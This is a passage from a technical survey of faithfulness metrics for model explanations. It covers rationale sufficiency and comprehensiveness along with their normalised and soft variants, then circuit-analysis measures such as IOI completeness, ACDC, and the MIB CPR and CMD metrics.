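The guarantee covers the predictor, but the selector still reads the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), argue that this is enough to make a rationale worthless as an explanation even when it meets the definition. The selector can infer the answer from the full text and encode it in its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word if the answer is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count words.

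Jacovi and Goldberg call these rationales Trojan explanations. They trained a separate classifier to guess a model's prediction from the mask alone, without any of the words, to test whether trained models could be producing such explanations. On IMDB film reviews, where random guessing is right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69% of the time for the 2016 design and 54% for FRESH. On AG News, which has four topics, it was right 41% and 35% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

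Jacovi and Goldberg ran a second experiment with counts of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar features, plus the length of the selected text. Counts from the selected words predicted the model's decision on IMDB 58% of the time for the 2016 design, compared with 51% for counts from the full review. They acknowledge that neither experiment proves that the predictor used these signals. The position of the selected words could differ between classes for other reasons, for example if people tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. But the experiments show that the selection carries information about the decision beyond the meaning of the words, and nothing in the design stops a predictor from using it.

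A selector can also mislead with words that look reasonable. Suppose a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human rationales to select words like "disappointed". It infers a negative label from "Iran" and selects "disappointed" to convey it. The predictor receives only that word and predicts "negative". If "Hawaii" replaced "Iran", the prediction would change, even though "Iran" was never in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

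Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the definition of faithfulness leaves out the reader. People read a highlighted passage as a causal account of the model's decision. They may take it as a summary, meaning that the model first selected the important parts and then decided from them, or as evidence, meaning that the model decided first and then selected supporting text. A selector that has already made a hidden decision produces neither a summary nor evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require *aligned* faithfulness, in which the causal steps the model follows match the ones readers will infer. They reject the easier remedy of training for plausible rationales, because it would reward a model for being persuasive even when it is wrong.

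They propose reordering the steps so that the predictor first makes its prediction from the full text. The selector then looks for a subset of the words on which the same predictor gives the same answer, and a final step verifies that it does. The selector can't pass a hidden answer to the predictor, because the prediction has already been made. Explaining the prediction also does not reduce accuracy, whereas on one set of film reviews the 2016 design made 160% more errors than a similar model given the full text.

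Verification guarantees only that the highlighted words support the prediction, which is a weaker claim than that the model relied on them. The word "nice" might pass verification as the rationale for a long, mixed review, even if the model judged the review on other grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that many subsets will pass, and look for ones that explain why the model chose one class over another. Verification is itself a sufficiency test on the predicted class, so their solution still depends on running the model on partial text.

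### Correcting for the model's answer to an empty text

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores depend partly on what the model predicts for an empty text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* when they applied both metrics to human rationales from six datasets. In one dataset, annotators highlighted personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Harmless comments had nothing to highlight, so their rationales were empty or nearly so. Because the model also predicted "no attack" for an empty text, these rationales scored as almost perfectly sufficient and not comprehensive at all, although they held no information.

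Carton and colleagues correct for this with the *null difference*, the drop in probability from the full text to an empty one:

$$N = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

They divide both drops by it. They also turn sufficiency around so that higher is better, and count negative drops as zero. Their formulas simplify to

$$\text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\, p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)\big)}{N} \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\max\big(0,\, p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)\big)}{N}$$

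with both results limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the worked example $N$ is 0.40, so "superb, loved" scores 0.90 for sufficiency and 0.75 for comprehensiveness. "Acting, ending" scores 0.05 and 0.025, which shows that these words are barely better than no words.

After normalisation, the rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments lost most of their apparent sufficiency. On FEVER, a large gap in comprehensiveness between the two classes nearly closed, which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias towards one answer. Similar gaps remained on two other datasets. The normalised scores are undefined when the model is as confident about an empty text as about the full one, because $N$ is then zero.

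The same study weakens the case for using human rationales as a gold standard. In one comment with two personal attacks, the annotator's rationale missed the second. The rationale had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the model could still rely on the attack left out. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. The same rationale can therefore receive different scores because the models differ. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found a related problem in the averaged scores, whose highest and lowest possible values depend on the model. It proposes a normalised version, which takes a lot of computation.

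### Removing words in proportion to their importance

The original metrics treat every word in a rationale alike. If two attribution methods choose "superb" and "loved" but disagree about which matters more, they get the same score. Deleting whole words also leaves text unlike the model's training data. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) addresses both problems by masking only part of each word's embedding, by an amount that depends on the word's importance score.

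For soft sufficiency, Zhao and Aletras keep each number in a word's vector with a probability equal to the word's importance score, and otherwise set it to zero. A word with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps about 80% of its vector. For soft comprehensiveness, they swap the probabilities of keeping and zeroing a number, so the most important words lose the most. They then apply the normalised formulas.

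Without a known correct explanation, they needed some other way to tell whether the soft metrics were better. They used *diagnosticity*, a measure from Chan and others, which is the share of cases in which a metric prefers a real attribution to a random one. Across four datasets and five attribution methods, the soft metrics did better:

| Metric | Original removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
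| Normalised sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The improvement is consistent, but three of these four averages are below one half, the rate at which a coin toss would pick the real attribution. Part of the reason may be ties, which count against a metric and become more common when negative drops are treated as zero. The attributions may also have often been no better than random. Diagnosticity assumes that they are better, so it cannot distinguish a bad metric from a bad attribution.

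The choice between the original and soft metrics can change a study's conclusion. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) used both on models for five languages, dividing each score by the score of random attributions. On the original comprehensiveness metric, a French model scored 1.51 and a multilingual model scored 1.06 on the same French tasks. With soft removal, both scored 1.10. Either the soft metric removes a false difference caused by damaged text, or it is not sensitive enough to detect a real one, and we cannot tell which from these scores.

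*ReAGent* (2024) extended the soft metrics to models that generate text. Because these models choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, *ReAGent* compares the whole probability distribution before and after removal. It measures the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) then reported a serious flaw in soft sufficiency. The metric keeps or erases each word at random, with the importance score as the probability of keeping it. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text and looks more sufficient. On IMDB reviews with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while common gradient-based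 methods kept about 20 words and got less than 0.09.

Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the words on average, and squaring them lowers the share to 36%. With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another language model, but they still beat two or three of the eight attribution methods on comprehensiveness for each model. Most methods gained an advantage on the sufficiency test only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly, but either is a problem for rationales, which should be short.

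### Raising the scores without better explanations

All these repairs assume that nobody is deliberately trying to get a high score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easy it is to get one by putting a wrapper around an existing model. The wrapper has a detector that recognises whether a text is an ordinary input, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale missing, which is possible because the partial texts look so unlike normal writing. For an ordinary input, the wrapper returns the model's usual output. It returns a probability of 1 for the class in question when given only the rationale, and 0 when given a text with its rationale missing.

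On ordinary movie reviews, the predictions and rationales stayed the same, and the model's F1 score was 92.4 before and after. The comprehensiveness of rationales from attention weights nevertheless rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Random rationales rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the real methods, scored without the wrapper. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original model was already 86% confident when given the rationale alone. On some other datasets, the detector misclassified a few ordinary inputs as partial ones, and the F1 score moved by up to 1.5 points.

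The wrapped model is a different model, and a defender of the metrics could reply that it does depend on the rationale as the scores indicate, but this is true only on partial texts, which users never give it. On the full reviews they do give it, its predictions and explanations are indistinguishable from the original model's. The attack is therefore most serious for leaderboards where researchers submit their own models. It is less serious for comparisons of several rationales for one untampered model, although even there the scores depend on how the model happens to treat fragments. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their metrics were the best ones when they introduced them.

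Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a method for catching selectors that encode the answer in their choice of words. EVAL-X is a separate model that learns to predict the correct label from randomly masked texts. It has no access to any code shared by the selector and predictor, so its accuracy should fall sharply when a rationale is only a code. Hsia and colleagues took the model's prediction and selected the ten words in the text most typical of that class in the training data, which reveals nothing about how the model made the prediction. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with the model's 92.5%, which was within the 10% margin they allowed for rationales that don't encode the answer.

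### The versions in use now

The original ERASER formulas come closest to being the standard version. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, presents them as "two widely adopted metrics", and Shanklin and colleagues use them as the reference definitions. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) applies the same formulas to models that check documents against data protection rules. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) cites ERASER for both metrics and reports them alongside infidelity and a normalised deletion score in tests on six large language models.

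Other researchers prefer the later versions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026), which studies models that classify human rights cases, uses the normalised metrics from Carton and colleagues and adds the F1 score that the classifier reaches from the rationales alone. Soft removal appears mainly in work on generative models and on the metrics themselves. Papers often call all of these "sufficiency", even though the scales run in opposite directions, so a score of 0.9 is good in the normalised version and very bad in the original.

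## Faithfulness in circuit analysis as recovered task performance

If a circuit carries out a task, it should still do so with every other component ablated. The usual test ablates those components, runs the model on a set of prompts for the task, and measures how much of the full model's performance remains. A circuit counts as faithful if it keeps nearly all of that performance.

### The indirect object identification circuit

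In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competitor is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

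Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they stop the Name Mover Heads from attending to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the logits. At each step they took the signal one head sends to a later part of the network, replaced it with the signal from a prompt with different names, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

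To evaluate the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that mention three unrelated names (mean ablation). No name repeats in these prompts, so the averages contain no information about which name to discard. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have included the fact that some name was duplicated, so the ablated heads could still have contributed to the task. The researchers averaged within each template to keep the grammatical information.

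Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

where zero is best. The result was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

That figure applies to one kind of ablation, and only to attention heads. The researchers left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer. The 87% therefore means that 26 of the 144 heads can recover most of the model's performance on the task when the MLPs are intact.

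The circuit also led to a correct prediction about new inputs. Since the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should do worse when both names repeat. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the indirect object by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on ablation. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit, and they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

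### Why the circuit also had to be complete

The circuit had several copies of each kind of head, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential of these heads "Backup Name Mover Heads". They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them.

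Wang and colleagues also found two Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names as the Name Mover Heads do but lower their logits. These heads make the model slightly worse at the task. The researchers speculate that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake produces a very high loss in training.

Recovered performance gives no reason to include the backup heads or the negative heads. The backup heads do little until something else fails, and leaving out the negative heads tends to raise the score. The researchers showed this with a naive circuit that had neither. It was closer to the full model than their own circuit was, at a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.46, although it omitted heads that they knew the model used.

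They therefore added a second criterion, completeness. The circuit and the model should match as they are, and they should still match after someone knocks out the same heads in both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and scores 3 if either of them works. $C_1$ alone also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But if the tester knocks out $C_1$ in both, nothing is left of the circuit and it scores 0, while the model still scores 3 thanks to $C_2$. The incompleteness score is 3, which reveals that half of the mechanism is missing.

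Completeness tests are better at detecting missing backups than missing negative heads. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 5 to the score and its negative heads subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit of helpful heads that add 3.5 matches the model exactly. If the effects add up, knocking out any of those heads lowers the circuit's and the model's scores by the same amount, so every incompleteness score is zero. The tests detect the missing negative heads only if those heads' effect changes when the tester removes other heads.

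A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built up one component at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. Their circuit did well on the random subsets and the classes, where the naive circuit did badly. But the targeted search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly on this search. Most of these subsets mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit, though faithful, is incomplete by this test.

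A third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For each component $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be large. In the example with two circuits, the parts of $C_1$ become necessary once $C_2$ is gone. Every component of the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low bar, and the researchers note that some heads contribute little.

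### Automated search and the KL divergence

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which decides which edges of the network's graph to keep. They replaced the logit difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities $p$ for every possible next token $w$ with the circuit's probabilities $q$:

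$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The change matters because the logit difference compares only two words. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.02 and all other words together 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.05, 0.002 and 0.948 has the same logit difference, about 3.2, because "Mary" is still 25 times as likely as "John". But the circuit would almost always continue the sentence with some other word. The KL divergence, which would be zero if the circuit matched the model, is about 0.87 (if the other words keep their relative probabilities).

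ACDC starts from the full graph and works back from the output, trying to delete each edge in turn. To delete an edge, it replaces the signal on that edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, on which the model has no reason to show the behaviour. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ the subgraph without the edge, the deletion becomes permanent when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

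A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task with the logit difference as its target, it recovered none of the negative heads. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so ACDC doesn't count the removal as a loss. KL divergence can reflect the change, but even with that target, ACDC kept the negative heads only at very small thresholds. An algorithm that searches for the smallest circuit with a good score will tend to drop components that barely affect the score.

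*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses a newer version of this score, $f = 1 - \text{KL}/\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence after cutting every edge. Khadka trained a single pruning program on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, with this score as part of its reward. Because the program might find circuits that scored well without being real, Khadka added two controls to the evaluation. One removed the circuit from the full model to check that the behaviour disappeared, and the other replaced the circuit with a random subgraph of the same size to check that the score collapsed. On seven behaviours outside the training set, both controls gave results at or near zero, as they should for a real circuit.

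### Helping the model and matching it

Most recent work reports recovered performance as a ratio. Let $m$ be the task score, usually a logit difference, and let $\varnothing$ be the empty circuit, in which the tester has ablated everything. Then

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ratio is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the empty circuit and 1 for one that scores the same as the full model. Subtracting the empty circuit's score corrects for what the network would answer anyway, much as Carton and colleagues' null difference does for rationales. It also has the same weakness, because the ratio becomes unstable when the full model barely outscores the empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) had to exclude one comparison for this reason in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

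The ratio can also go above 1, and researchers disagree about whether that is good. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, point out that people use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model do the task. Others want every component with a real effect on it, including harmful ones. Many studies mix the two, for example by searching for all influential components and then scoring the result by how well it performs. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid, so they split faithfulness into two metrics:

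$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the method finds components that help performance, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from matching the model, so 0 is best. Both average over many circuit sizes, so that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on the choice of one size.

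The table gives some invented examples.

| Recovered performance $f$ | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 at every size | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 at every size | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 at every size | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 over half the range of sizes, 0.75 over the other half | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Circuits with $f = 1.25$ have the best CPR in the table, but their CMD is no better than that of circuits that lose a quarter of the performance. A value above 1 usually means the circuit omits something that lowers the model's performance, such as a negative head. Omitting it is fine if the goal is to find which parts make the model succeed, but it is an error in an account of how the model reaches its actual output.

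Rai and colleagues report a real case from entity binding, a task in which a prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They looked for circuits with 5% of the edges of Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit found on entity-binding prompts alone had $f = 0.80$, and one found on a mixture of entity binding and another task had $f = 1.25$. The mixed circuit performs better, but its $f$ is further from the full model's value of 1 (0.25 away, compared with 0.20).

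### Results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on the *MIB* metrics. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and the organisers scored them on a private test set. The table shows the IOI results for some of the submissions and for EAP-IG, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge.

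| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | not reported | 0.72 | not reported |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid-Ens, which averages four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping, which drops edges with inconsistent effects | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| IPE, which scores whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

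Hybrid-Ens did best on CPR, while the method that drops inconsistent edges did especially well on CMD. Neither the old nor the new methods were reliable across all models and tasks. IPE was among the best on GPT-2 small but not much better than random on Qwen. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the method that drops inconsistent edges did worse than a plain version of edge attribution patching, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 (lower is better).

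A method's CPR and CMD cannot describe the same circuits. Hybrid-Ens has a CPR of 2.43, which is the average of $f$ over all circuit sizes, so the average distance of $f$ from 1 must be at least 1.43 for those circuits. Its CMD is 0.03, so it must have produced one set of circuits to perform well and another to match the model. The high-CPR circuits have, on average, more than twice the model's logit difference, so they are poor descriptions of what the model does.

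A low CMD is also weak evidence that a method's small circuits are faithful, because the integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges therefore get 80% of the weight. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance below 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that, its CMD would be only 0.02. The circuit that ACDC found for the number task had about 0.2% of the edges.

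The benchmark has one direct check of whether a method finds the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the IOI task with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they knew which edges were in it. They scored each method by how often it ranked a true edge above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. In the results from Arad and colleagues, EAP-IG (inputs) scored 0.71. Edge attribution patching with mean ablation scored 0.78, although its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.29, about ten times worse than that of EAP-IG (inputs). This result comes from one artificial model, but it suggests that the method with the most faithful circuits is not always the best at finding the true one.

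### A circuit that outperforms its model

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies it in three models with three to four billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 small. A prompt might contain twelve labelled lines, with a complaint about cold soup labelled "bar" and a description of a lovely evening labelled "foo", followed by an unlabelled sentence for the model to label. The score, called the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

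According to Gao and Gao, the model uses the prompt as a small lookup table. "Writer" heads store the type of each sentence at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads match the new sentence to the stored types and copy the matching labels. "Brake" heads suppress the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent examples. Knocking out 24 brake heads in Qwen3-4B nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

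To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the circuit's heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt (resample ablation). They did this only at the last position and ran all earlier positions normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. The table gives the margins in Qwen3-4B, calculated from the differences they report. "Foo" and "bar" are symbol labels, and the rare labels are made-up words such as "zorp".

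| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 circuit heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random heads from the same layers | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 circuit heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the exact figure depends on the formula. As a simple share of the intact margin, it is 49% for symbol labels and 59% for rare labels. With the ratio $f$, which subtracts the score for keeping no heads, it is 59% for symbol labels and 51% for rare labels. By both measures, the 79 heads do far better than random ones.

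Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that they had found while studying prompts whose labels were ordinary words. The resulting circuit of 189 heads has more than twice the intact model's margin. They explain that the late heads still missing from the circuit reduce the margin on balance. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the other heads in those layers does not reduce performance.

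This conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to find everything that helps. But the circuit does not meet Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires it to score similarly to the model even before any of its parts are knocked out. For symbol labels, the margin with only the 189 heads differs from the intact model's by 0.89, while the margin with no heads differs by 0.69. The 189-head circuit has an $f$ of about 2.3 and the empty circuit has an $f$ of 0, which is closer to 1. The empty circuit is still not a better explanation, and the random controls show that the 189 heads do the task. However, the model's margin of 0.55 also depends on heads that lower it, and the 189-head circuit lacks many of them.

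The study also makes minimality harder to apply. No single reader or brake is necessary, and removing any one head in Qwen3-4B had an effect of at most 0.14. Gao and Gao argue that this is almost unavoidable, because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They did not run the test from Wang and colleagues, in which a head can become necessary once others are removed. Instead, they describe whole populations of heads and compare each population with random sets of the same size.

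### Dependence on the prompts

All these scores are averages over a set of prompts, and an average can hide large differences. If a model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 5, both average 3.5 and the circuit appears perfectly faithful. CMD has the same problem, because it compares the circuit with the model after averaging. The KL divergence is safer because it is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel out.

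The prompts also define the task, and Mueller and colleagues note that this includes the prompts that supply the replacement activations. If the replacement prompt for IOI swaps a name for a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

Rai and colleagues tested how well a circuit found on one version of a task stays faithful on other versions. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some IOI variants used the passive ("John was given a drink by"), reversed the order of the names, added a third person, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the edges, and measured each circuit's $f$ on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its $f$ was lower than that of the target variant's own circuit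 by more than random variation between test sets could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Across three models, only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions. IOI, the task on which the field has relied most, was among the worst, with 3 pairs out of 21. One of the largest losses came from changing which item the prompt asked about, which most people would consider trivial. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts that listed eight boxes and asked about the first, but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

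Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. If only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, so they give most weight to the seven pairs where neither did. Even those failures may be partly due to the search method, which keeps a fixed number of edges and could drop some that matter little for one phrasing and more for another. The two circuits in those seven pairs typically shared 45% of their combined edges, not much less than the 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. Whether the cause is the model or the search method, a high score on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a high score on another.

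A high score does not show that there is only one mechanism, either. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The arithmetic circuit had $f = -0.17$ on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic, so neither worked on the other task. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, as well as or better than the separate circuits. It had the same number of edges, and 98% of them came from one or both of those circuits. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that it combined two mechanisms. The result is common but not universal, since two of the nine mixtures did not show it with a cruder search method.

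They propose inferring the number of circuits from the data. They estimate how much every edge contributes on each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns of contributions, and look for one circuit per group. The grouping separated the prompts of different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and in four of those pairs each group's circuit clearly worked for one variant and not the other. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

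## Whether an explanation must be needed, be enough or predict changes

Faithfulness tests check for three things. Comprehensiveness measures whether the highlighted words were needed for the model's output. Sufficiency and recovered performance measure whether a selected part is enough by itself. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation measure whether importance scores predict changes in the output. These tests can contradict each other even on a model with only three features, no noise and nothing to estimate.

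### A model with three features

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the model's score be

$$s = 0.1 + 0.6 \max(a, b) + 0.2\,c$$

Having $a$, $b$ or both adds 0.6 to the score. In a review classifier, $a$ and $b$ could be two words of strong praise, and $c$ a milder word. When all three are present, the score is 0.9. The table gives the results for four rationales.

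| Rationale | Score from the rationale alone | Score without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $a, c$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $a, b$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Among the rationales with one feature, $a$ is better on sufficiency and $c$ is better on comprehensiveness. Feature $a$ produces most of the score alone, but removing it does not lower the score because $b$ has the same effect. Feature $c$ produces little of the score, but no other feature can replace it. The two metrics also rank the longer rationales differently, since $\{a, c\}$ is better on sufficiency and $\{a, b\}$ on comprehensiveness.

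Attributions have a similar problem. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ values of 0, 0 and 0.2. Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, because they split the shared 0.6 equally between $a$ and $b$. The next table shows how these two attributions and a third perform in two tests, one that removes single features and one that removes pairs.

| Attribution ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Infidelity, single features (lower is better) | Infidelity, pairs (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation, single features (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation, pairs (higher is better) |
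|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The occlusion numbers exactly predict the drop from removing any single feature, but they predict no drop when $a$ and $b are both removed, and the real drop is 0.6. The Shapley values are right about that pair. For each of the other two pairs, they predict a drop of 0.5 and the real drop is 0.2, but their average error is still smaller. So which attribution is better depends on how many features the tester removes at once, even with the same metric, model and input. The correlations change from 1 to −1 only because the example is so small, with three comparisons in each column.

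The third attribution has zero infidelity on pairs, but it gives $c$ a negative value even though $c$ never lowers the score. Removing $a$ and $c$ together lowers the score by 0.2. The attribution already assigns 0.3 to $a$, so it must assign −0.1 to $c$ for the two to sum to 0.2. Someone who tested only pairs would find no error in this attribution and could wrongly conclude that $c$ counts against the prediction.

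### A circuit that is enough but not needed

The same formula can describe a network with three internal components. If a researcher proposes the circuit $\{a, c\}$ and ablates $b$, the score stays at 0.9, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's performance. The circuit $\{b, c\}$ also recovers 100%. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits with perfect scores, each leaving out a component that the other considered essential.

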